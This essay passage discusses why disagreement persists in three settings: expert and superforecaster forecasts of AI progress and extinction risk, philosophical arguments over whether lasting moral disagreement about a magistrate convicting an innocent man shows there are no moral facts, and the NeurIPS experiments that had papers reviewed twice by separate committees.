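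A theorem by Robert Aumann limits how far different evidence can explain lasting disagreement. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people with identical priors must give the same probability once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. If forecasters who have exchanged estimates still disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed. Identical priors are an obvious candidate, because two people need not have the same ones.

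Participants may also not have weighed the evidence rationally. Karger and colleagues, who reported the tournament results in 2025, think the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants were good Bayesians. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they wouldn't soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They point out that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

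The first observation doesn't seem decisive to me, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024. The second is better evidence of bias, because a high prior for extinction gives nobody a reason to misjudge what other people think. But different priors and biased searching can operate together, and either could keep people disagreeing about a matter of fact.

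### What has resolved since 2022

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

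The experts did better on AI, although both groups underestimated progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
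| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology.

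The experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. That is about as strong as the evidence in the Bayesian example, but it bears on a different hypothesis. It supports the view that AI is improving quickly, which is only one step in the case for extinction. A sceptic can accept all four results and still think that AI systems won't try to kill everyone, or that doing so would be too hard.

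The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had been more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. This was a weak test, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. More questions will resolve in 2030.

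The outcome in 2100 may not show which group gave the better probability either. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the experts will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%. Because both groups considered it so likely, it would be almost no evidence for one forecast over the other.

Some beliefs about AI have changed. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel forecast twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. The scale put credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

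On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that can outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

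In 2022, by contrast, the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The 2026 panel was a different group answering a different question, so the gap doesn't show that superforecasters have completely changed their minds. The older definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Definitions make a large difference even within one group. The 2022 superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", which only had to pass four specific tests, would exist by 2060.

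The repeated question about 2040 is better evidence that people changed their minds. We would expect this change if both groups were learning from the same developments in AI, although they could also have been influenced by each other or by the general mood. The survey's published highlights don't cover extinction, so we can't tell from them whether the largest disagreement has narrowed.

### Whether the participants had enough information

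These debates may have been too short to test whether disagreement survives full information. The tournament's participants argued mostly in comment threads. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came, and another thought such threads were unsuited to questions this complex. The adversarial collaboration added video calls, but the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on it, which is less than a week's work. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether people who met in person and worked together for longer would have converged more.

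More time might have reduced the disagreement, but people often keep their views even when they can run experiments together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done research with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many described a better understanding of when each theory holds, which can be progress even if nobody changes their mind.

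The reply is strongest if "full information" means every relevant fact, including how AI systems built in 2050 will behave. Nobody in either debate had that information, and having it would end the disagreement. If "full information" means all the evidence available today, the participants may have come much closer to having it, and the Bayesian example shows why they could still disagree. More debate would help them share what they knew, but it could not give them evidence that didn't exist yet.

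People who disagree about the merit of a poem may also find that further discussion stops changing their minds. From outside, their debate could look the same as the one about extinction forecasts. To treat a lasting disagreement as a sign that there is no right answer, we would need some reason to think that the people involved had not just run out of evidence.

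## Punishing an innocent man to stop a riot: whether lasting moral disagreement shows there is no fact

The forecasters who argued about extinction may simply have run out of evidence. Philosophers can avoid that problem by inventing a case and stipulating the facts. In one well-known case, a magistrate can't find out who committed a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. He knows that if he punishes nobody, a mob will attack the minority it blames and kill several people. The question is whether he may prevent the riot by convicting a member of that minority whom he knows to be innocent.

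Some people say the magistrate may punish an innocent man to stop a riot, because it would save lives. Others say a court must never punish a man for something he didn't do, however much good would come of it. Philosophers have often used this example to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. If two people accept every detail of the story and still disagree after long reflection, missing evidence doesn't seem to be the reason, and perhaps there is no fact about what the magistrate may do.

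*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody believes or any society practises. Antirealists deny this, and one of their oldest arguments starts from moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks a thing bad and another thinks it good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

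### What the surveys found

In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for evidence that some moral disagreements would last. One example was a survey the psychologist Kaiping Peng conducted with Doris, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich. Americans, mostly of European descent, and Chinese people living in China read a version of the magistrate's story in which a police chief and a judge imprison the innocent man. The Americans were more likely to say that the officials had acted wrongly and deserved punishment, while the Chinese participants were more likely to hold the would-be rioters responsible.

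Doris and Plakias cited these data as unpublished. The study seems never to have appeared as a paper of its own, so its sample size and methods are hard to check. *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (Robson, 2022) lists further unpublished data that Stich and Edouard Machery shared in 2021, but no replication seems to have been published.

Even if the result is sound, it shows that two groups answered differently, not that they still disagreed after scrutiny. The participants didn't hear each other's reasons or reconsider their own. A person can also blame both the rioters and the officials, so part of the difference may be in whom people thought of first.

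Better-documented studies of a similar choice have mixed results. In *trolley cases*, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, or pushes a large person in front of it. Hauser and colleagues (2007) found little difference between cultures in a survey of people in six countries, including Brazil and India, and Moore and colleagues (2011) found little difference between Americans and mainland Chinese. But Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) found that Chinese respondents were less willing than Americans or Russians to divert the trolley. If people in China were generally readier to sacrifice one person for many, we would expect them to be more willing. The answers to the magistrate survey may instead reflect attitudes to courts, public order or collective responsibility.

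Doris and Plakias gave more weight to research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honor" in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen found that white southerners were more likely than northerners to accept a violent response to an insult. They traced this to settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a man with a reputation for violence was less likely to have his cattle stolen. In one experiment, they wrote to employers as a job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his fiancée, and southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. Doris and Plakias thought it unlikely that ignorance of some fact or bad reasoning on one side explained the difference. They presented it as a plausible but unproven case of lasting moral disagreement.

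Machery, Kelly and Stich (2005), in *Moral Realism and Cross-Cultural Normative Diversity, Comment on Henrich et al*, were more confident about another set of findings, which they call a clear case of fundamental moral disagreement. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play economic games. In one, a player offers a stranger part of a sum of money, and if the stranger rejects the offer, both get nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. But a player may offer half because he thinks it fair or because he expects the stranger to reject anything less, so the offers are an indirect measure of what people think is right.

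### From different moral codes to no moral facts

The modern form of the argument comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought there were no moral facts at all. His version, from *Ethics* (1977), goes roughly like this:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods and between groups within a society.
2. The best explanation is that people's moral beliefs reflect their ways of life. It is less plausible that people perceive objective values and that most of them perceive those values badly.
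3. So we should not suppose that moral beliefs report objective values.

For example, Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He thought disagreement among scientists does not support a similar conclusion, because they disagree when they have to speculate from too little evidence.

Anthropologists and historians can check the first step, and they can at least investigate the second, which is about what causes people's beliefs. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, explaining moral beliefs by people's ways of life leaves open whether moral facts exist. Someone who grew up among monogamous people may believe in monogamy for that reason, whether or not monogamy is right. At most, Mackie's explanation removes one reason for believing in moral facts.

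A stronger version relies on a particular kind of disagreement:

1. People disagree about whether the magistrate may convict the innocent man.
2. Some of them would still disagree if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, reasoned soundly and were impartial.
3. The best explanation of such a disagreement is that there is no fact for either side to get right.
4. So there is probably no fact about whether the magistrate may do it.

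The first step is empirical and easy to establish by asking people. The second is a prediction about people in conditions that nobody has been in. Evidence bears on it, but it also depends on what counts as sound reasoning and impartiality, which we cannot settle with a survey. The third step is philosophical and assumes that if there were a fact, people in those conditions would usually find it. The philosopher David Wiggins stated this assumption as the claim that if something is true, people will converge on it under favourable circumstances.

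A realist could reject that assumption and say the moral facts exist but we cannot know them. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, defends a strong form of realism but still thinks this reply would be very little comfort, because it would make moral knowledge impossible. Most realists dispute the second step instead.

Enoch also shows that defending either the second or the third step makes the other harder to defend. If somebody reasons unsoundly only when he contradicts himself, it is easy to believe that two sound reasoners could disagree about the magistrate. But their disagreement would prove little, because people can hold crazy but consistent views about physics too. If we instead count every false belief as a failing, a disagreement between two people with no failings would suggest that neither belief is false, but a realist would have no reason to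 think such a disagreement is possible. The argument needs a standard between these extremes, such as making no logical errors and having all the relevant evidence.

### Explaining the dispute away

Realists offer *defusing explanations*, which attribute a moral disagreement to an error people could make even if there were a fact. Enoch thinks self-interest is the most powerful of these explanations. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries ought to give away nearly all their money to relieve famine. Nearly everybody rejects this. If Singer and Unger were right, self-interest could easily explain the rejection, because people who admitted it would have to either give up most of what they own or think of themselves as terrible people.

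Self-interest also predicts which moral views people hold. Enoch notes that it would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North saw nothing wrong with it. Mathematicians rarely have so much to lose from a theorem, which may explain why they disagree less. People also disagree more in other subjects when their interests are involved, as with creationists and biology.

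This explanation works much less well for the magistrate, because the people who answered the survey had nothing to gain from the fate of an imaginary prisoner. Self-interest could still have shaped the habits of thought they brought to the story, if people who fear riots more than wrongful arrest have learned to excuse officials who keep order. But we would need evidence about those fears, and the story doesn't contain any.

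Robson argues that the participants' answers reveal partiality, which ideal judges would not have. Researchers could test for some kinds of partiality by changing the story. If people approve of convicting an innocent stranger but not an innocent member of their own ethnic group, most of us would call that bias, and they might take the judgment back once they noticed. The charge is harder to apply to someone who approves in both cases. A critic who says she cares too much about the crowd and too little about the individual is taking a side on the moral question they disagree about. Calling her partial for getting that question wrong assumes that it has a right answer.

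People may also disagree about the non-moral facts. Although the story says that the conviction will prevent the riot, a reader may doubt that anyone could know this, or expect the truth to come out and cause a worse riot later. Such doubts probably explain some of the moral disagreement, as disagreement about deterrence does in debates about the death penalty. Researchers could ask participants what they thought would happen and compare only those who believed the story.

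Few on either side think that this would remove all moral disagreement. Enoch doubts that a Nazi would come to support human rights just by learning about the physiology of pain. Smyth (2021) goes further, arguing that ignorance of non-moral facts will almost never explain away the disagreements that should worry a realist. Pointing to shared values doesn't help much either, because people who disagree about convicting the innocent man may all care about justice and saving lives but differ over which should take priority. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, rejects C. D. Meyers's attempt to explain disagreement away in this manner.

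### Disagreement among people who have thought hard

Since nobody has met a perfectly informed and impartial person, some antirealists look at moral philosophers, who seem to come closest. These philosophers have studied one another's arguments for years and still disagree about cases like the magistrate's. Brian Leiter gives special weight to such disagreements.

Derek Parfit, a realist, replied in 1984 that it was too early to draw conclusions, because people had worked on ethics independently of religion for only a short time. That is a fair reason for caution, but it would be much less convincing after another five hundred years of the same disputes. David Brink adds that most people have never tried to make their moral beliefs coherent, which may be a failing in itself. We can't use the honour research to answer this point, because it measured what people ordinarily think. Fitzpatrick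 (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, examines the claim by Doris, Plakias and Stich that such disagreements are hard to explain away in the usual ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, confident estimates are premature until philosophers have a clear list of what counts as a failing. They disagree about that too, for example about whether emotion distorts moral judgment or is needed to judge well.

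Enoch raises a deeper problem with an example from arithmetic. Joan and John, who are both intelligent, sober and careful, do the same long calculation and get different results. Even with no other evidence that either of them slipped, we conclude that one of them made a mistake, not that the sum has no answer, because we already believe that such calculations have one correct result. Now suppose that Dana thinks the state should ban certain drugs and Dan thinks it should not, and neither shows any sign of carelessness. A realist can treat their disagreement as evidence that somebody has made a mistake, as we do with Joan and John, while an antirealist will treat it as one in which nobody has. The conclusion we draw from a disagreement therefore depends on whether we already believed the question had a correct answer.

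Suppose, for illustration, that careful people are twice as likely to remain divided about the magistrate if there is no fact as they are if there is one. Seeing them remain divided should then lower someone's probability that there is a fact from 50% to 33%, or from 90% to only 82%. Enoch accepts that the disagreement has some weight for a person who starts out neutral, but he thinks it has little force by itself against anyone with good independent reasons for realism.

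The comparison with arithmetic also supports realism less than it first seems to. Joan and John can check each other's working, and people who do this nearly always find the slip, which is part of why we trust that there is one even when nobody finds it. Dan and Dana have no such record. Physicists who disagree also tend to agree on which experiment would settle the matter, whereas people who disagree about the magistrate may not agree on what would count as settling it. Enoch replies that agreement on method may be rarer than it seems, since creationists reject the scientific method and we don't count them as physicists. He adds that treating disagreement about method as a sign that there are no facts repeats the original argument at another level. He is right about the logic, but a realist still has to explain why moral disputes so seldom end with one side finding its mistake.

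There may also be a fact that neither side knows. Sarah McGrath (2008) argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. If she is right, well-informed people who disagree about capital punishment or eating meat don't know the answer, and both sides should be less confident. Her argument wouldn't affect claims that hardly anyone who believes in right and wrong denies, such as that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children.

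### An argument that applies to itself

If lasting disagreement among careful thinkers shows that there is no fact, philosophy has very few facts. Philosophers have argued for centuries about free will, the nature of the mind, what it takes to know something and whether moral facts exist. By the same reasoning, there would be no fact about whether moral facts exist, so the argument would undermine its own conclusion that there are none.

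Mackie's position looks awkward for a similar reason. He was reluctant to suppose that most people perceive moral values badly, but willing to say that nearly everybody is mistaken in thinking moral values are objective. Enoch points out that it isn't clear what justifies treating the two kinds of mistake so differently.

An antirealist could answer in two ways. He could accept that there are no facts in philosophy either, but then he can't claim that antirealism is true. Or he could find a difference between moral questions and questions about morality. For instance, people's views about honour seem to follow how their communities make a living, and it is less obvious that anybody's view of moral realism does. If this difference is real, his argument does not apply to itself. But the argument then depends on where people's beliefs come from, and their disagreement is only one piece of the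 evidence.

So we can't conclude from lasting disagreement alone that there is no fact, as the debate about extinction already gave us reason to think. This leaves open whether there is a fact about what the magistrate should do.

### Questions with no answer among questions with one

Both sides can also accept that some moral questions have objective answers and others don't. Machery and colleagues conclude only that there is no fact of the matter about *some* moral issues. Enoch's realism says that there are some objective moral truths, without claiming that every moral question has an answer.

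The magistrate's case shows how a gap might arise. Suppose somebody thinks that the magistrate may not convict the innocent man to save two people but must do so to save a million. It is hard to believe that the conviction would be wrong if it saved 4,316 people but permissible if it saved 4,317. There may be a range of numbers for which neither answer is correct, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Or perhaps justice to one person and the lives of others have no common measure, so neither outweighs the other.

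Indeterminacy is plausible for borderline cases, but it doesn't fit this dispute very well. People who disagree about whether the magistrate may convict don't usually call the case borderline, and each side is sure of its answer. If the answer is indeterminate, both sides are wrong. Enoch notes that a proposal meant to avoid saying one side is mistaken therefore implies that both are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that competent people would probably notice if a question were vague and stop holding confident views about it, yet the fiercest disputes are often among competent people.

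Indeterminacy could also be too widespread for a realist to accept. If it explains most serious moral disagreements, then most of the moral questions people care about have no answer, and a realist is left with undisputed truths, such as that pain is bad.

### Disagreement without fault

A relativist thinks that moral claims can be true, but only relative to some standard. Suppose Maria says the magistrate may convict the innocent man and Tom says he must not. On the crudest version of relativism, Maria is reporting that she approves and Tom is reporting that he doesn't. Both reports can be true, so Maria and Tom are not disagreeing, any more than if she said she was hungry and he said he was not. This is a common objection to simple forms of relativism.

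Some philosophers avoid it by saying that moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. If Maria wants the official to convict the man and Tom wants him not to, they can't both get what they want, even if neither has a false belief. Others think that Maria and Tom believe contradictory things and that their disagreement can still be faultless, like the one about the scary rollercoaster. The philosopher Max Kölbel has defended the possibility of *faultless disagreement*. There is a short argument that it is impossible:

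1. Either the magistrate may convict the man or he may not.
2. If he may, Tom believes something false.
3. If he may not, Maria believes something false.
4. Anybody who believes something false has made a mistake.
5. So either Maria or Tom has made a mistake.

The argument applies equally well to rollercoasters, so anyone who believes in faultless disagreement has to reject one of its steps. Kölbel answers that a claim can be true relative to one person's perspective and false relative to another's. On his view, people are mistaken when they believe something that isn't true relative to their own perspective, so it may be that neither Maria nor Tom is mistaken.

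John MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) develops a related view, on which the truth of a claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Maria's belief is true and Tom's is false by her standards, and the reverse holds by his. Nobody can call both beliefs true, so Maria and Tom really do disagree. But each may have been perfectly reasonable in believing what is true by their own standards.

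Relativism describes arguments about food and rollercoasters quite well. It is harder to accept in the magistrate's case, because Tom thinks an innocent man is going to prison. The relativist lets Tom say that Maria's belief is false, but also wants him to agree that she hasn't gone wrong in holding it, and he may well disagree. The disagreement between Maria and Tom also doesn't establish relativism, which is only one explanation of why they might never agree. Other explanations are that there is no truth on the question, or that one of them is mistaken.

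Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) uses fault to test whole subjects. A subject has *cognitive command* if we can know in advance that any disagreement within it must involve somebody's cognitive fault, unless the disagreement is due to vagueness. One person might lack information that the other has, judge in poor conditions, or reason badly or with prejudice. The vagueness can be in the terms or in the standards for how much evidence is enough.

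Wright compares this to what we expect of devices that are meant to represent something. If two cameras photograph the same scene and the pictures differ, at least one camera had a different view or wasn't working properly. Counting cells passes the test, because if two people get different totals, either somebody has miscounted or they disagree about a vague case. Humour seems to fail it, because two people can understand the same joke perfectly and disagree about whether it is funny, with no guarantee that one of them has missed something.

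The short argument about Maria and Tom could make the test too easy to pass. If a false belief is always a cognitive fault, then humour has cognitive command too, because one of them must be wrong about the joke. Wright therefore needs a fault in how somebody reached the belief, in addition to the belief being false. In later work, he also questioned whether we are entitled to the first step of the argument when a disagreement is about taste.

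Cognitive command clarifies what realists and antirealists disagree about, but it does not settle who is right about morality. Some psychological difference between Maria and Tom must make her approve and him disapprove. He might, for example, imagine the prisoner's situation more vividly than she does. That could be a shortcoming in Maria, or Tom could be giving one vivid thought too much weight. Enoch thinks that whether we call such a difference a shortcoming depends largely on whether we already believe there is a moral fact for one of them to miss.

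### What ideal judges would say

Some philosophers give agreement under ideal conditions a larger role. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that the truth is the opinion that everyone who investigates would finally agree on. On that view, if the dispute about the magistrate would continue however long people investigated, there would be no truth about it, and we could conclude this without an inference to the best explanation.

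As a general account of truth, Peirce's view has trouble with lost facts. If a technician washes the dish before anybody counts the cells, investigators may never be able to recover the number, but the dish still held some number of cells. Peirce could say that people *would* have agreed if they had been able to investigate properly. That seems right, but in this case, at least, the number of cells would explain the agreement. On the view that ideal agreement *makes* a moral claim true, the agreement explains the truth of the claim, much as Hume's joint verdict of good critics sets the standard of taste.

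In papers from 1986, Peter Railton used ideal conditions to explain what is good for a person. He argued that something is good for you if a fully and vividly informed version of you, who reasoned without error, would want your actual self to want it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

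This kind of account doesn't require everybody to agree. A well-informed Lonnie may want quiet evenings and a well-informed Maria may want parties, and there is a fact about what is good for each. Persistent disagreement about which life is better might then show only that people hadn't specified whom it was better for. To extend the account to right and wrong, Railton asks what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everybody's interests equally. On his account, whether the magistrate may convict the man depends on how the conviction would affect all those interests, including people's interest in having courts they can trust. That question is hard but largely factual. However, Tom may reject this account of rightness altogether, because he thinks the innocent man has a claim that no total of interests can override.

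David Sobel (1994) raised a different problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. To compare two lives fairly, the ideal judge would have to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who knows everything else can't know some lives this way. For a person raised in a closed religious community, what life is like may depend on never having experienced the alternatives. A judge who has already lived in a big city can't experience that life as the person does, and if she forgets the city first, she can't compare the two. The order in which she experiences them may also change what she prefers, and we have no way to tell which order is right.

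The same difficulty arises in the magistrate's case. An ideal judge would need to know vividly what it is like to sit in prison for another man's crime and what it is like to lose a child in a riot. The verdict might depend on which of these the judge learned last. If so, two people with all the same information could disagree because they learned it in a different order, and there might be no single answer to what everybody would think with full information.

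In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit hoped that we would have similar moral beliefs if we all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He did not think that agreement makes moral claims true, but he considered disagreement under these conditions a real threat to his view, so his hope is a bolder prediction than the claim that somebody must be wrong whenever people disagree. He spent much of the book arguing that three rival moral theories, developed carefully enough, support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

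How bold Parfit's prediction is depends on what counts as a distorting influence. Suppose Maria still defended the conviction after years of careful thought, and Parfit took this to show that something was distorting her judgment. Then no disagreement could count against him. To make the prediction testable, he would have to list the distortions beforehand in terms that don't mention the verdict, such as being tired, bribed or misinformed. We can check for these without first deciding what the magistrate may do.

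### Whether agreement would show a fact

If a survey of every country found that everybody condemns the magistrate, some realists would treat this as evidence for a moral fact. They already point to the spread of agreement that slavery is wrong. Sneddon (2009) sets out the comparison with science behind this idea: scientists from very different cultures can usually agree on how good an explanation is, and the best account of this agreement is that there is something for them to be right about. If agreement in ethics grew in the same way, it might have the same explanation.

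But people could also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with a moral fact. Almost anybody can imagine being the innocent man, so everybody has an interest in living under courts that don't punish innocent people. Sharon Street argues that evolution explains much of our agreement on basic values, because creatures who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not they ought to have cared. Enoch remarks that one way to reach moral agreement is to eliminate everybody who disagrees. The world's agreement that slavery is wrong came partly from argument, but also from wars, laws and changes in how people earn a living.

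Enoch bases his realism on deliberation rather than agreement. He argues that we can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without supposing that some answers are better than others, and that this is a reason to believe in moral facts whether or not they explain anything. He concedes that realism would be somewhat more plausible if moral agreement supported it as well.

Agreement is better evidence of a moral fact when people reach it independently and against their own interests, as would have happened if slaveholders and slaves from separate traditions had both concluded that slavery was wrong. In the magistrate's case, we might ask people who live in constant danger from riots, and who trust their courts never to arrest them, whether he must let the innocent man go. Even if they agreed that he must, their agreement might come from sympathies that all humans inherited. An antirealist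 can accept every such finding as evidence about human beings rather than about moral facts.

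## Conference papers reviewed twice: low agreement and what later success shows

Researchers also disagree when they judge one another's papers, but their disagreements are easier to test than the one about the magistrate. Conference organisers can send the same paper to two committees and check years later what became of it.

### The two NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences. At least three reviewers normally score each submission, and an area chair, a more senior researcher, recommends whether to accept it. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine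 Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
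| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejections expected by chance | 75% | 77% |

The chance figures describe committees that pick papers at random. If two committees each accept a random 25%, they disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the papers, and each rejects 75% of the papers the other accepts. The real committees agreed more often than this, but a rerun would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Cohen's kappa for the decisions was about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021.

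Both experiments have limits. The 2014 sample is so small that a second committee might have kept anything from 38% to 64% of the accepted papers. In 2021, authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing their reviews, and the figures count these as cases where the committees agreed. Without them, the share of papers that got different decisions rises to 26.6%. Some authors in 2021 put more effort into answering whichever committee had given them better scores, and for 50 papers they answered only that one.

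### Why selective conferences look more arbitrary

Beygelzimer and colleagues measure arbitrariness as the share of accepted papers that a rerun of the review process would reject. This share tends to rise when a conference accepts fewer papers, even if its reviewers are just as good. In the talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, Lawrence explains that a selective conference has more papers it could accept by mistake.

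Suppose a committee accepts 80% of the papers that belong in the programme and 10% of those that don't. If 50 of 100 submissions belong, it accepts 40 of them and 5 others. A second committee with the same skill would reject about 28% of these 45 papers. If only 10 submissions belong, the first committee accepts 8 of them and 9 others, and the second would reject 57% of these 17. The committees disagree on fewer submissions overall, 19% instead of 25%, because they both reject most of them, but an accepted paper is more likely to have got in by luck.

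The 2021 data show the same pattern. The committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. If the conference had accepted only papers recommended for these presentations, the committees would have rejected 89% of each other's choices, compared with 97% by chance. Part of this disagreement may arise because organisers also choose talks for their broad appeal. If the conference had instead taken the papers it actually accepted plus the rejected papers that area chairs were willing to move up, the figure would have been 43%.

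Lawrence adds that the quality of papers varies continuously and that many lie close to the acceptance line. The 2021 organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of answers, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way. This is noise even in the narrow sense, because the chairs themselves accept that the decision was partly chance. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. These shares are rough, because the organisers received answers about only 99 of the 203 split papers. If we count borderline cases as agreement, the share of different decisions in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%.

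### How much of a score is shared

Cortes and Lawrence used the scores from 2014 to estimate how much reviewers have in common. Their model splits the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* into three parts:

score = *fᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*.

Here *f* is the part of the judgment that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is the reviewer's general leniency, and *ε* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Once we remove leniency, the shared part accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the variance. Cortes and Lawrence call the other half subjective.

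That label goes beyond the data, because *ε* would also include the effects of a careless misreading or a reviewer's bad mood. Hönekopp could separate lasting opinions from such accidents by having people rate the same faces again, but here each reviewer scored a paper only once.

The shared part may also be smaller than half. Cortes and Lawrence point out that the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, which is close to 0.50. But the model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of three reviewers should then have a correlation of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages implies only about 0.29 between individuals. Reviewers on one committee therefore seem to have agreed with each other more than with those on the other, as happened on the NIH grant panels.

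A likely cause is that reviewers of the same paper read each other's comments and adjust their scores. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes this problem in a similar model, which attributes the agreement reviewers reach in discussion to the paper itself. Huang, an independent researcher, used public scores for 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. For the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per committee, but the actual figure was 26.6% after excluding withdrawn papers. The ICLR estimates are therefore probably somewhat low.

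Submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold over those years, but Huang found no robust rise in disagreement. Disagreement seemed to increase when the number of reviewers was held fixed, but about two-thirds of that increase disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers, so it came largely from changes in which papers reached a decision.

### Reviewers' scores and seven years of citations

If reviewers' shared judgment reflects something real about a paper, it should predict how the paper fares later. Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 submissions had received by 2021. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers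 had identified poor papers well but had struggled to identify good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

The correlation between scores and citations looked strong when accepted and rejected papers were combined. But the accepted papers had come out earlier and received publicity from the conference, so acceptance itself may have caused part of the correlation. Comparing papers within each group avoids this problem but introduces another, called *restriction of range*. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, which leaves little variation to relate to citations. Hönekopp's raters agreed less about the middling faces for a similar reason.

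We can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose that scores and the logarithm of citations follow bell curves, that they have a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and that the conference accepts the quarter with the highest scores. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among rejected papers, which is what Cortes and Lawrence found, and about 0.15 among accepted papers. The real figure of 0.05 is about two standard errors lower. Restriction of range therefore explains part of the gap between the groups, and chance could explain much of the rest. (The calculation is rough, since acceptance did not depend only on scores and almost half of the rejected papers are missing.)

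Restriction of range can also make reviewers seem to disagree completely. One experiment found no agreement among reviewers of top-quality grant proposals. In response, *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used real grant reviews to show that estimates of agreement will often be zero when they include only the top proposals.

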